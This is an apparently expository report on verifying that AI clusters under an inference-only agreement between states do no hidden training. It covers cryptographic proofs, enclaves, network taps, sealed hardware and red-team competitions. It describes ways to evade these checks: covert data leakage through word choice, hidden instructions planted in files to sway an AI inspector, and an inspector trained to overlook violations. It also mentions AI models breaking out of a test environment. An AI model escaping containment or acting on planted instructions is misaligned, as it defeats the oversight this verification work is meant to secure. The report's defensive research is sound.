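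At that rate, proving all of a cluster's work would take about 110 more clusters. Proving 3,000 random segments would take about 5,600 server-hours, or 0.6% of what the cluster does in a month. The estimate could easily be several times too low, because FlashProve handled texts of only 1,024 tokens and longer texts need more computation. Even so, with sampling, the amount of computation looks manageable much sooner than a comparison with full inference suggests. *AViD Workshop 2026* goes further and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

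Proofs of training are less advanced. A frontier training run processes trillions of tokens, while *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took about 131 seconds to prove the steps it covers for 512 tokens on its largest model (13 billion parameters). Committing to the weights took roughly another half hour.

Labs would have to translate their models into a form that the proof system accepts, and hyperscalers would have to provide the extra chips. Chip designers would have to document how their chips round numbers, since a proof that reproduces a result exactly has to match every rounding step.

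Some questions cannot be put into this form. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) warns that checking claims that depend on an outside judgment, such as a physician's opinion, may itself expose sensitive data. Telling safety research from more dangerous work raises the same problem, because someone has to read the work to classify it.

### An AI inspector that forgets

An AI inspector could read the prover's files in place of a human. The two sides would first agree on a model, its instructions and a single question, such as "Does this record contain any training?" Each side would check the model's hash before the model was loaded onto a sealed server in the neutral data center. The prover would then send the files. A simple program outside the model would let through only "yes", "no" or "unclear", however much the model wrote. Afterwards, the operators would wipe the server's memory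 and both sides would confirm the erasure.

Both sides can read the program that limits the answer, but Harack's point about reading every byte does not extend to the inspector's judgment, because nobody can read billions of weights and know how the model will respond. The sealed server protects the secrets even if the inspector is unreliable, but it does not help make the verdict correct. The prover could hide instructions in its files telling the inspector to answer "no", or whoever supplied the model could have trained it to overlook certain violations.

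Harack and colleagues call for "meta-evaluations", ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims. To test an inspector, each side could prepare files containing known violations, mix them with innocent files and count the inspector's mistakes. The prover should not be able to tell which version of the inspector it will face, because it could then practise against that version.

An open model that everyone can test would be a better start than one provided by a lab, which competitors might suspect of favouring its maker. Labs would also have to put their files in a form the model can read. The hyperscaler would supply the sealed server, and the chip designer would have to show that no data remains in the chip's memory afterwards. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists using AI for confidential analysis among the questions for future research, so the 2027 pilot should not depend on it.

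### What OpenMined and its partners have shown

The demonstration that Harack cites took place in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it was meant to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it without handing over their data. Anthropic used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, as a stand-in for its secret models. The standard small version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GLM-5.1. The UK AI Security Institute used five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, as a stand-in for its confidential tests.

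Each organisation put its real material on its own server beside a fake version with the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using the fake versions, then submitted it with rules on what the code could use and who would receive the results. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed all the code. The model and the five rows then travelled over encrypted connections to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, where the model ran on the rows. Nvidia and Microsoft provided the services that checked the attestation.

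The results went only to the researcher who had started the run, and the enclave then deleted its data and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly all the time reaching agreement.

The reviewers learned what the test code did, and the researcher learned the results and the full architecture of the model. Neither side had to show the other its weights or test rows, although both were publicly available. Harack's description of a test on private data therefore fits the system's purpose better than the data it actually processed. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the pilot did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' actual secrets. The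 pilot also left open how to hide a model's architecture, how to coordinate many chips, and whether the timing of messages between chips would reveal secrets.

OpenMined came closer in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), published on August 27, reported that outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google DeepMind model with secret weights. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used questions that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

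Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in *Double Blind Evals*. Removing Google's proprietary functions from the model's software would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code, a limit AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild identical copies of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in the checking. Partners who want to improve AI testing can accept that arrangement, but a rival state could not.

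CAISI joined this work in March 2026, when it signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or tests must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards and guidance on measuring, for example, how much AI raises productivity. The announcement does not mention clusters or compliance with agreements.

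The agreement could still help start a verification project, because it gives CAISI a formal partner with working software. If the terms allow, the partners could ask a lab to load a month of cluster records into an enclave and run an agreed program that reports only whether all the work was inference. They could also seek funding from Coefficient Giving, whose multi-year commitment OpenMined credits with carrying the work from early prototypes to the Gemini test.

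### Checks that reveal too much or too little

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a verifier that can keep asking questions can learn more with each one. If it may ask whether a model has more parameters than any number it chooses, each answer can halve the range, so 20 answers are enough to single out one possibility among a million. Two totals that are harmless separately can also expose a secret if they cover the same records except for one customer's, because the difference between them is that customer's figure.

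Some proofs leak in a similar way. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is fast partly because it reveals a few of the model's weights and internal values in each proof. A proof for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 3.4 megabytes, roughly half of it for weights. After 3,000 proofs, the verifier would hold about 5 gigabytes of weight data, some of it repeated. That is more than a third of the model's size at two bytes per weight. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, avoids this by masking every weight-dependent value with fresh random numbers, so its privacy guarantee does not weaken as proofs accumulate.

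The partners should agree in advance on the list of questions and a limit on the total number of answers, and both sides should keep a log. Requests for exact figures, or for the same check on slightly different sets of records, are warning signs. The limit needs to leave some room for extra questions, because a verifier with a genuine suspicion will need to ask more.

A check that keeps nearly everything secret may prove almost nothing about compliance. For example, a chip can issue a genuine attestation for software that includes a remote login, which an administrator can then use to change the code. Fingerprints of a model's internal activity have a similar weakness. According to *DiFR*, a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, then run it through the correct model and earn a perfect score, because the fingerprints would match even though the model hadn't written the text.

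Officials can test whether a check detects unreported training by having someone secretly train a small model on a test cluster before they run the check. Recomputation from the operator's own logs would fail this test, since the operator would leave the training out of the logs.

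## Adding verification to hardware already in use

A network tap could record what a dishonest operator leaves out of its logs, but someone has to install it in a data center that is already running. Most chips that will do frontier work in 2027 already have final designs, so engineers cannot add verification circuits to them. They can only update the chips' software or attach devices around them.

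### How long a new chip feature would take to spread

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that count their own operations, and that these chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough.

A simple calculation gives a similar picture. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the feature were ready today and every new chip had it, manufacturers would have to ship another 20.2 million chips before half of all chips had it, assuming that nobody retires an old one. Half coverage therefore comes when the stock has doubled. The same rule works for computing capacity:

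years to half coverage = years of development + years for installed capacity to double

Longer development also raises the target. If capacity doubles every year, the world would have the equivalent of 57 million of today's chips after 18 months of development, and manufacturers would then have to add that much again. The table starts from December 2026. Its doubling times are assumptions, and its last column uses the four years from the published estimate.

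| Development time | Capacity doubles every year | Capacity doubles every two years | Four years to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 4 years | End of 2031 | End of 2032 | End of 2034 |

Even the earliest date is 18 months after the deadline for the inference-only pilot. If only three-quarters of new capacity had the feature, reaching half coverage would take about 1.6 doublings of capacity instead of one. Half coverage would also not be enough for this agreement, because a state could do its forbidden training on the other half.

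### The options, from least to most intrusive

The downtime entries below are inferences from the physical work involved.

| Option | What it can show | Cost | Likely downtime | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware updates | That a chip is genuine, what software it runs, roughly where it is | Mostly engineers' time | One restart per server | Chip designer, for signed firmware and documentation; hyperscaler |
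| Power and usage meters | How hard the chips are working | Low where meters already exist | None, or a short shutdown to fit a new meter | Hyperscaler, for rack access; lab, for sample workloads |
| Network taps | A fingerprint of the data crossing each cable | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration device | A short interruption on each link | Hyperscaler, for network plans; lab, for complete workload records |
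| Sealed enclosures | Whether anyone has opened the server, and possibly what enters and leaves it | No reliable figure | Hours or more per server | Hyperscaler; server manufacturer; chip designer |
| New chips | Signed counts of operations and other detailed claims | Years of design work | Replacement of the old machines | Chip designer |

### Using security features the chips already have

According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), many processors, AI chips and network chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. On Nvidia's H100, the operator can turn on this feature, called attestation, by changing settings and restarting. A cluster of 10,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 1,250 servers, so restarting 50 at a time would take only 4% of the cluster offline.

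Pour Demain's test on eight H200s shows that confidential computing now works across several AI chips in a single server. Ansari's report that it does not yet work across several chips still holds for large clusters.

The H100 also has built-in counters for operations, memory use, power, and data passing between chips. A firmware update could turn these into a rough meter, but Nvidia would have to write and sign the update. Engineers built the counters to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers this the weakest of three designs for counting operations on the chip, and recommends it only for domestic rules with cooperative operators.

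### Checking where a chip is

Software can also estimate a chip's location from signal delay. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

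An operator can delay the reply to make a chip appear farther away, but cannot make it appear nearer. A chip in Beijing would need about 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not appear to be in the same city. To cheat, the operator would have to extract the signing key and put it in another machine near the server.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and that setting up and maintaining them would cost less than $1 million over several years. The chip designer has to provide the signing software, and the hyperscaler has to let the messages through. The lab that uses the chips has little to do.

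Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that customers could install to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, and was considering options for older ones. The software could help an honest operator prove where its chips are, but a rival state would probably want to control some of the servers itself, particularly given the dispute over back doors in American chips.

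IFP wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks to prevent smuggling. These checks cannot distinguish training from inference, but they could help find undeclared clusters. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company but located facilities that house only 15% of the total. The search for facilities covered only large sites, so a fuller one would find more.

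A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, so a missing reply has to count as a warning. The verifier therefore needs a register of which chips exist and who owns them. Ansari considers such a register achievable in the near term.

### Power and usage meters

Data centers already measure their electricity use, and large training runs draw high power for long periods. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can have similar power use, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

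Adding network and chip usage data helps. One set of classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but they were distinguishing training from other computing, and the operators were not trying to hide anything. Verifying the inference-only agreement requires distinguishing training from inference, possibly when the operator is disguising the training. Even a 5% false alarm rate would be too high for routine accusations, since weekly checks on 50 honest clusters would raise 130 false alarms a year.

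The operator might also alter the readings. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting two eight-chip H100 servers with a control board that starts before the rest of the machine. The board checks the other components' firmware and signs the power readings, which makes the readings harder to forge. A separate device in the cluster then compares them with a signed list of the jobs the operator declared.

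Lucid Computing aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would help detect large diversions, but the specification for the 10,000-chip cluster also covers a prover who diverts only a tenth of the chips. Such a prover would reach the halved threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ operations in about 145 days, and its hidden work could stay within the meter's error throughout, so the verifier would need other evidence to catch it.

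### Fingerprinting all traffic in and out of a cluster

Network taps can provide that evidence without any change to the AI chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses taps as the default source of evidence and does not require any chip that both sides trust. Powerful machines do the recomputation, while much simpler devices handle security-critical jobs such as hashing. Simple devices are easier to inspect and have fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit.

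*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the most detailed plan for such a tap. It places a gateway on every link between the data center and the outside world. Incoming internet traffic is usually encrypted, so the gateway sits just behind the point where the data center decrypts it. Data travels in packets, each with a header that says where the packet is going and a payload that contains the message. The gateway handles them as follows:

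1. It overwrites the header fields in which the prover could hide a message, such as port numbers. The replacements are random numbers that both sides help to generate. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the prover cannot send a message through their timing.
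3. It computes a hash of the payloads and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The prover stores the original data. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the prover sends the matching data to a secure facility for recomputation.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give both sides a copy of what passes between the parts of the gateway. The prover can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them.

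The hashes can still leak information if each one covers too little text. If each hash covers a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and look up each hash it receives. The paper estimates that one specialised chip could recover a passage of ordinary text shorter than seven tokens within a month. It suggests sending at least ten tokens together, or computing one hash for every 100 packets.

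#### Bandwidth and storage

The paper assumes a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. Each token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes, most of it standard formatting:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second

That is 320 gigabits a second. A programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could hash some 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits. Storage for a year would be as follows:

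| What | Who stores it | Amount | Approximate cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash per packet | Verifier | 200 petabytes | €3.6 million |
| Original outgoing data | Prover | 1,260 petabytes | €22.5 million |

The prover's storage cost comes from the paper, and the verifier's is calculated using the same price per drive. Both estimates are deliberately high. Computing one hash per 100 packets would reduce the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes, and the prover could use much less space by leaving out the standard formatting around every token. The paper estimates that the prover's drives would cost less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, so storage is unlikely to prevent adoption.

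#### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Recomputation has to tolerate small differences between chips, which gives a dishonest operator some freedom to choose words that carry a hidden message. The paper estimates this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could send 40 megabits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000-chip cluster would need about 46 days. Software that always produces the same answer on the same hardware would remove most of this freedom. The paper cites DeepSeek's release of such software for a frontier model as evidence that this can work at scale.

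A prover could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the point where each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about a thousand bits a day, even from 200,000 chips.

The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the cluster, but it does not stop the work itself. This is a strong protection when the result is a new model of a terabyte or more. It is weaker for automated AI research, where the result of an expensive experiment may be as short as "method B works better", so even a thousand bits can matter. To catch such experiments, the verifier needs evidence from inside the cluster, for instance from taps on the cables between the AI chips. The paper leaves these taps for later work.

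The verifier also has to be sure that data cannot leave by another route. An unmonitored cable, a radio transmitter or a disk carried out by hand would bypass the gateway, but the paper leaves physical monitoring to others.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. The paper describes a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the speed its example requires. Hardware can probably be much faster, since other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange uses dozens of programmable taps to timestamp trades. A small demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one server for recomputation.

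### Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s

Amodo's pilot follows the same general approach. Its taps would fingerprint the rack's traffic, and *DiFR* would compare the recomputed answers with the record. A rack is a useful size for a first attempt because one small team can still inspect every cable in it.

Alongside the pilot, Amodo is working on packet hashing, tap design and memory wiping. Memory wiping matters because a prover could otherwise keep an undeclared model in spare memory and resume training it between checks. In a common method, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for all of it back. If the device returns the data correctly and quickly, it had no room to keep anything else.

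Amodo's announcement contains no results, so it supports testing the approach but doesn't yet show that it works. Amodo has also published a progress review of the field, which, according to Lucid Computing, found significant progress on algorithms but rated several other parts "not on track", including the security of the recomputation servers, physical security, and ways to show that taps have been installed correctly.

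A tap on the wrong cable produces a genuine record of the wrong traffic. To confirm that the taps are in the right places, the verifier needs the hyperscaler's network plan and must check that it matches the cabling in the building. Lucid Computing considers the number of devices and the need to check their installation the hardest parts of expanding from two servers to 100,000 chips, and says that nobody has solved this.

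Partners can improve their chances by asking the hyperscaler to help choose the tap points before anyone builds the device. They should also check early that the lab keeps the records needed for recomputation.

### Sealed enclosures and FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would combine monitoring with a sealed enclosure. An extra "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor would check the instructions and data passing in either direction, count the computation, and sign claims about the work. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

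Three versions matter for installed hardware, and they differ in where the guarantee processor goes:

- **Inside the chip or its package.** This requires a new chip, so it would spread as slowly as the dates above suggest.
- **Beside the chip on the circuit board.** The AI chip itself could stay the same, but the manufacturer would probably have to redesign the board and the cooling around it.
- **At the edge of a sealed server.** The enclosure surrounds an existing server, and the guarantee processor checks only the cables that enter and leave it. This is the most plausible retrofit.

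Sealing the whole server also avoids a bandwidth problem. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with the other AI chips in its server, more than 20 times the outgoing traffic of the entire 100,000-chip cluster in the fingerprinting example. A guarantee processor around each chip would have to handle that flow. One at the edge of the server would not, but it could not observe what the eight chips send each other. Ansari notes that the published designs do not yet address how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip.

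Repairs are another difficulty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, so a 10,000-chip cluster would have about five a day. Some would require a technician to open an enclosure, and the verifier would have to witness the repair or inspect the new seal. The hyperscaler may find this oversight harder to accept than the price of the enclosures.

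FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think that strong physical protection could take several years. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether external devices can verify every chip that lacks its own security features. FlexHEG is therefore a poor choice for the 2027 pilot, although a simple tamper-evident seal on each server could be useful.

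Ansari also describes a design that works only in new chips. It would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, and stop the chip when its permission to compute ran out. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, which is attractive, but Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave enough room to defend a block against physical attacks.

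### What is ready and what is still research

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. The ratings come from published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to checking what existing clusters do.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' usage records; rough power monitoring; workload classification with a cooperative operator; physical inspections |
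| Near term | Location checks by signal delay; a chip register; attestation built on commercial confidential computing; workload classification that withstands evasion |
| Needs research and development | On-chip counting of operations; attestation that withstands a state; proof of how a model was trained; FlexHEG |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments have signed for it; limits on network speed built into chips |

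Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most important for treaties are also the least mature. That is true of the mechanisms on Ansari's list, but it has no separate entry for network taps, which avoid many of the delays of designing a new chip. The fingerprinting gateway has no hardware prototype, so it would probably fall under "needs research and development" today. But most of its components are already on sale, so it could mature faster than a feature that requires a new chip.

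*How to Catch a GPU* is more optimistic about declared facilities. It examines whether a set of policies would still work if the forbidden computation needed fewer chips, rather than how ready each mechanism is. It expects that inspectors, cameras, external measurements and recomputation could together keep declared facilities under control, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. A shutdown is reliable, but it would end the inference that both states want to keep. The paper therefore supports the claim that states could stop violations at declared sites, but gives less reason to think they could do so while leaving useful AI running.

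The paper predicts that verification will fail first at finding undeclared sites. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden copy of the example cluster would be at that limit.

### A pilot of a fully verifiable data center

IFP wants AIVEC to coordinate a pilot data center that combines the separate devices. IFP argues that testbeds and prizes can produce components and reveal their weaknesses, but may not show whether the components work together on frontier workloads at an acceptable cost. It expects the partners to need a series of pilots before they have a complete design.

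Using the devices together would first test whether their evidence is consistent. Suppose the power meter indicates that the cluster was 90% busy, the lab's records account for 80%, and the taps show nothing unusual. The difference could come from hidden training or from an error in the meter. Engineers can learn how often such mismatches occur when labs are honest only by running all the devices on the same machines for months.

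They would also learn how false alarms add up. If the meters, taps, attestation and cameras each raise one false alarm a year, and any alarm is enough for an accusation, the cluster will face about four false accusations a year, but the specification allows only one. Requiring two systems to agree would make false accusations much rarer, but a prover could then avoid accusation by defeating three of the four systems instead of all of them.

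Slowdowns combine in the same way. Confidential computing reduced inference speed by about 7% in Pour Demain's test. If, for illustration, the taps and enclosures each reduced the remaining speed by 5%, the cluster would lose about 16% of its speed. A hyperscaler might accept any one of these losses but refuse all three together.

The pilot would also expose gaps that tests of individual components cannot. A tap's record is complete only if no other cable leaves the room, and an attestation report cannot rule out that someone has tampered with the network. Aarne proposes linking attestation from the individual components with tamper-evident cameras and access logs, so that outsiders can check the state of the whole data center. A pilot would show whether this combined system still works when a technician replaces a server overnight. It would also test how the system handles software updates.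 When the operator installs an urgent security fix, the hashes change, and every chip will fail attestation until the verifier approves the new version.

According to IFP, RAND estimates that a data center designed to protect model weights from hostile states would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full commercial scale. These figures are a rough guide to the cost of a verifiable data center, which would need much of the same physical security plus the verification devices. Even the proof of concept would cost about four or five times CAISI's current annual budget, so the pilot would depend on donated hardware and outside money.

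At least one hall in the pilot should contain servers that have been in commercial use for a year or more, with their original cables and an imperfect network plan, and the hyperscaler should still have to keep its customers' services running. A new building may appeal to the partners because they can choose the cabling and leave room for every device, but a pilot held only there would not show them how to convert an existing data center.

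## Testing the technology by trying to defeat it

A pilot data center can show that the devices work together, but not that they would catch a cheat, because everyone running an ordinary pilot wants them to work. Testing that requires someone to attack the devices as a dishonest prover would. IFP argues that any agreement that needs verification gives both sides strong reasons to cheat, including by tampering with the devices. Developers will therefore have to keep finding and fixing weaknesses, as software companies do.

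### An attacker who owns the building

In the inference-only agreement, the prover owns the data center, employs its technicians and always has possession of the hardware. It may also have a state's money, laboratories and hackers. If the design of a device is public, the prover can build copies and practise defeating them for years before touching the real one.

Commercial security usually deals with a different attacker than AI verification does. A company that rents a cloud server worries mainly about criminals who break in over the internet. The cloud operator shares that worry because it would lose customers after a breach.

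| | Commercial cloud security | Verification between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Outsiders on the internet, or a dishonest employee | The operator and its government |
| Physical access | Guards and locked doors keep attackers out | The attacker has the keys |
| Operator's interest | Protecting its customers | Possibly hiding a violation |
| Outside help | The chip designer works with the operator to repair weaknesses | A government may order the chip designer to help the attacker |

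Current confidential computing does not withstand a capable attacker with physical possession of the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that signed reports from the machine's own hardware are unlikely to be enough by themselves when a hostile state controls the data center. Measurements from outside the machine should resist some kinds of manipulation better.

How strong a device has to be depends on who might attack it. MIRI points out that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. A device that fails against a state may still be good enough for a domestic regulator, so testers should report which attacker they assumed.

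Unlike an ordinary thief, a cheating prover also has to stay unnoticed for months while it diverts hundreds or thousands of chips. A seal that the prover can break is still useful if the prover cannot repair it convincingly before the next inspection. This is why participants at the AViD workshop were interested in layered defenses and tamper detection, which make secret cheating harder even if they cannot prevent it.

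The prover needs protection too, because the verifier could use a device to spy. A red team should therefore have one group play a prover who hides training and another play a verifier who tries to extract model weights or customers' requests through the device.

### Reviewing the design on paper

The easiest test is to show the design to skilled attackers before anyone builds it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* invites such criticism and expects the design to go through red-teaming "on the drawing board" before it is ready for the laboratory. A mistake that takes an afternoon to correct in a drawing may take months to correct in a finished circuit board.

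Reviewers can also consider attacks that nobody would carry out in a test, such as IFP's examples of blackmailing an employee and hiding a back door in the hardware. A device could pass every practical test and still depend on the honesty of one technician. For the inference-only pilot, reviewers could list everyone who can replace a network tap or approve a firmware update, then ask what would happen if any one of them worked for the prover.

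Formal verification proves mathematically that software or a circuit behaves as its specification requires. Adam Chlipala of MIT told the AViD workshop that cheaper formal verification could play a major role in eliminating vulnerabilities. A small device that only computes hashes should be easier to verify this way than an AI chip. But a proof covers only the behavior in the specification. Neither a proof nor a paper review will find a badly made board or a tap on the wrong cable.

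### Tests on real hardware

Researchers can look for some practical faults before they have any AI chips. Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* offers qualified researchers free use of a test site in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they learn. They can install monitors around real cable paths and see how access controls and maintenance schedules affect the work. However, the site has no network for training large models and does not guarantee AI chips, so it is unsuitable for studying what training on a large cluster looks like from outside.

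Lucid Computing's European testbed adds AI chips and an independent opponent. The testbed is inside a government-funded research institute whose clusters do real work for domestic users. The devices on its two eight-chip H100 servers have to check where the computing takes place, whether the work matches the declared jobs, and which model the servers have loaded.

Lucid Computing builds and repairs the system, while the institute has technical authority over the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, which Lucid Computing does not review in advance. The partners agree on rules for publication before testing begins and will publish negative findings along with positive ones. This arrangement makes it much harder for Lucid Computing to prepare the devices for known attacks or hide a failure.

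Besides the 10% limit on errors in estimating computation from power use, the testbed's targets are to detect when someone moves the chips without permission, to detect network traffic above an approved level, and to repair every serious vulnerability found in the test. None of these targets sets a rate for missed violations or false alarms. A system could therefore meet every target and still miss more than the 5% of violations allowed by the specification for the inference-only pilot.

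Lucid Computing does not appear to have published any test results yet. It announced the project in the summer of 2026 and gave itself 18 months, so the final results may not arrive until early 2028. The inference-only pilot is due by the end of 2027, so its builders should ask for interim findings.

Even good results would have limited reach. Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that it can measure and limit unintended information leaks but not eliminate them, and that the system will not be ready for a treaty. The testbed still fills a large gap. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's progress review ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field and found that nobody had begun red-teaming recomputation. Lucid Computing plans to build a recomputation system that red teams can attack in its partners' clusters.

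### A competition between cheats and inspectors

A red team hired for one project may run out of ideas. IFP proposes an "adversarial grand challenge", a competition that would give several teams a lasting reason to find new ones. Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea.

National AI institutes, AI companies and other groups would submit designs for verification systems. Judges would review the designs on paper and select the best. Each selected team would get a budget to build devices and full access to a small cluster, for instance one drawing less than 1 megawatt. The team would run real AI workloads there under mock agreements with the other teams.

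In a competition, a team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Each team could install any device on its own cluster but would need consent to install one on another team's. This would reproduce the main features of the threat, in which each potential cheat controls its own hardware and the others have to negotiate for access.

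IFP's sample agreements vary greatly in how hard they are to verify. One allows inference but not pre-training, the long first phase of training on huge amounts of data. Others forbid inference on certain dangerous virology topics, ban a specific model and its close variants, or require a particular safety control. The hardest would permit reinforcement learning only to better align a model with human intentions. IFP says this may be impossible to verify even in principle.

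The organisers would have to scale the thresholds down. One megawatt can run roughly 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the chips in the example cluster. At the speed assumed for that cluster, they perform:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

In a two-week round, the whole small cluster would perform about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. A threshold of 5 × 10²² operations would therefore test whether the other teams could catch someone who diverted about a tenth of the chips for the whole round. The original threshold of 10²⁵ would be useless here, since a team using every chip would need about 290 days to reach it.

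#### Rules for accusations and disclosure

The prize for catching a violation could encourage teams to guess. Suppose a correct accusation earns a reward *R*, a false one costs a penalty *F*, and a team believes there is a probability *p* that its rival cheated. Accusing pays off on average when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*R* + *F*)

With a reward and a penalty of $100,000 each, a team would gain on average by accusing whenever it was more than 50% sure. To discourage accusations below 90% certainty, the penalty would have to be $900,000, which few teams would risk. IFP's requirement of proof is more practical, if the judges reject accusations without evidence they can check and charge teams for repeated false ones.

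Before each round, every team should also give the judges a sealed statement of whether it plans to cheat and how. Otherwise, if a team cheated without being caught and chose not to claim it, the organisers would never find out. After the round, winners should have to disclose their methods, or they could save their best trick for a larger prize.

IFP considers it virtually impossible for such a competition to match what the best state attackers might do against a real agreement. It thinks the competition is better than developing devices without quick feedback from opponents, but no substitute for testing by intelligence services and leading hackers. The teams will have less time and money than a state and will look for the easiest way to win, so a component may survive only because nobody attacked it. The organisers should record which components each team attacked and pay someone to attack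 the neglected ones.

### What intelligence agencies can add

IFP wants intelligence agencies to attack the pilot data center. These agencies can try methods that a prize competition cannot safely include, such as tampering with parts before delivery, and they know which attacks foreign states have already used. Their time is scarce, so they should start after earlier tests have removed the simple mistakes.

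An agency that defeats the technology may want to keep its method secret, so the partners should agree beforehand that the agency will report at least which component failed and roughly how much effort the attack took. Otherwise, if the agency reported nothing, the other partners couldn't tell whether it had found a flaw. A few engineers with security clearances could receive the full details and fix the flaw.

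A rival state will run its own tests on a device, but its acceptance is weaker evidence that the device is secure than it may seem. If its hackers have secretly found a way to defeat the device, the state has a strong reason to sign the agreement. Each side should therefore have its own experts attack the final design, and the agreement should let either side demand a replacement if it finds a weakness later.

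### When verification weakens security

A verification device also gives thieves new ways to attack a building that may hold extremely valuable model weights, because it adds software, cables and visits by technicians. The device can cause harm even if nobody hacks it. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. For instance, an accurate power meter might show a rival how much computing a country can use in a crisis.

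IFP faces this conflict in its own plans. Besides the verifiable data center, it wants the US government to build a prototype high-security cluster that could hold sensitive models from private labs. The cluster would meet level 4 or 5 on RAND's security scale, where 5 is the highest. IFP wants to keep the two facilities separate because some verification mechanisms may give outside attackers and insiders more ways in. The possible insiders include the AI models in the data center, a reasonable worry after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July. The high-security cluster should still allow as much verification as possible without becoming less secure.

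The same argument could be used to rule out adding devices to ordinary data centers. IFP replies that no commercial AI data center is close to level 5, so retrofitting existing ones would not necessarily compromise their security. This is a fair answer to the general objection, but it does not show that any particular device is safe. A weak device could let an ordinary criminal steal what previously only a state could. The conflict will also grow as commercial data centers improve their security.

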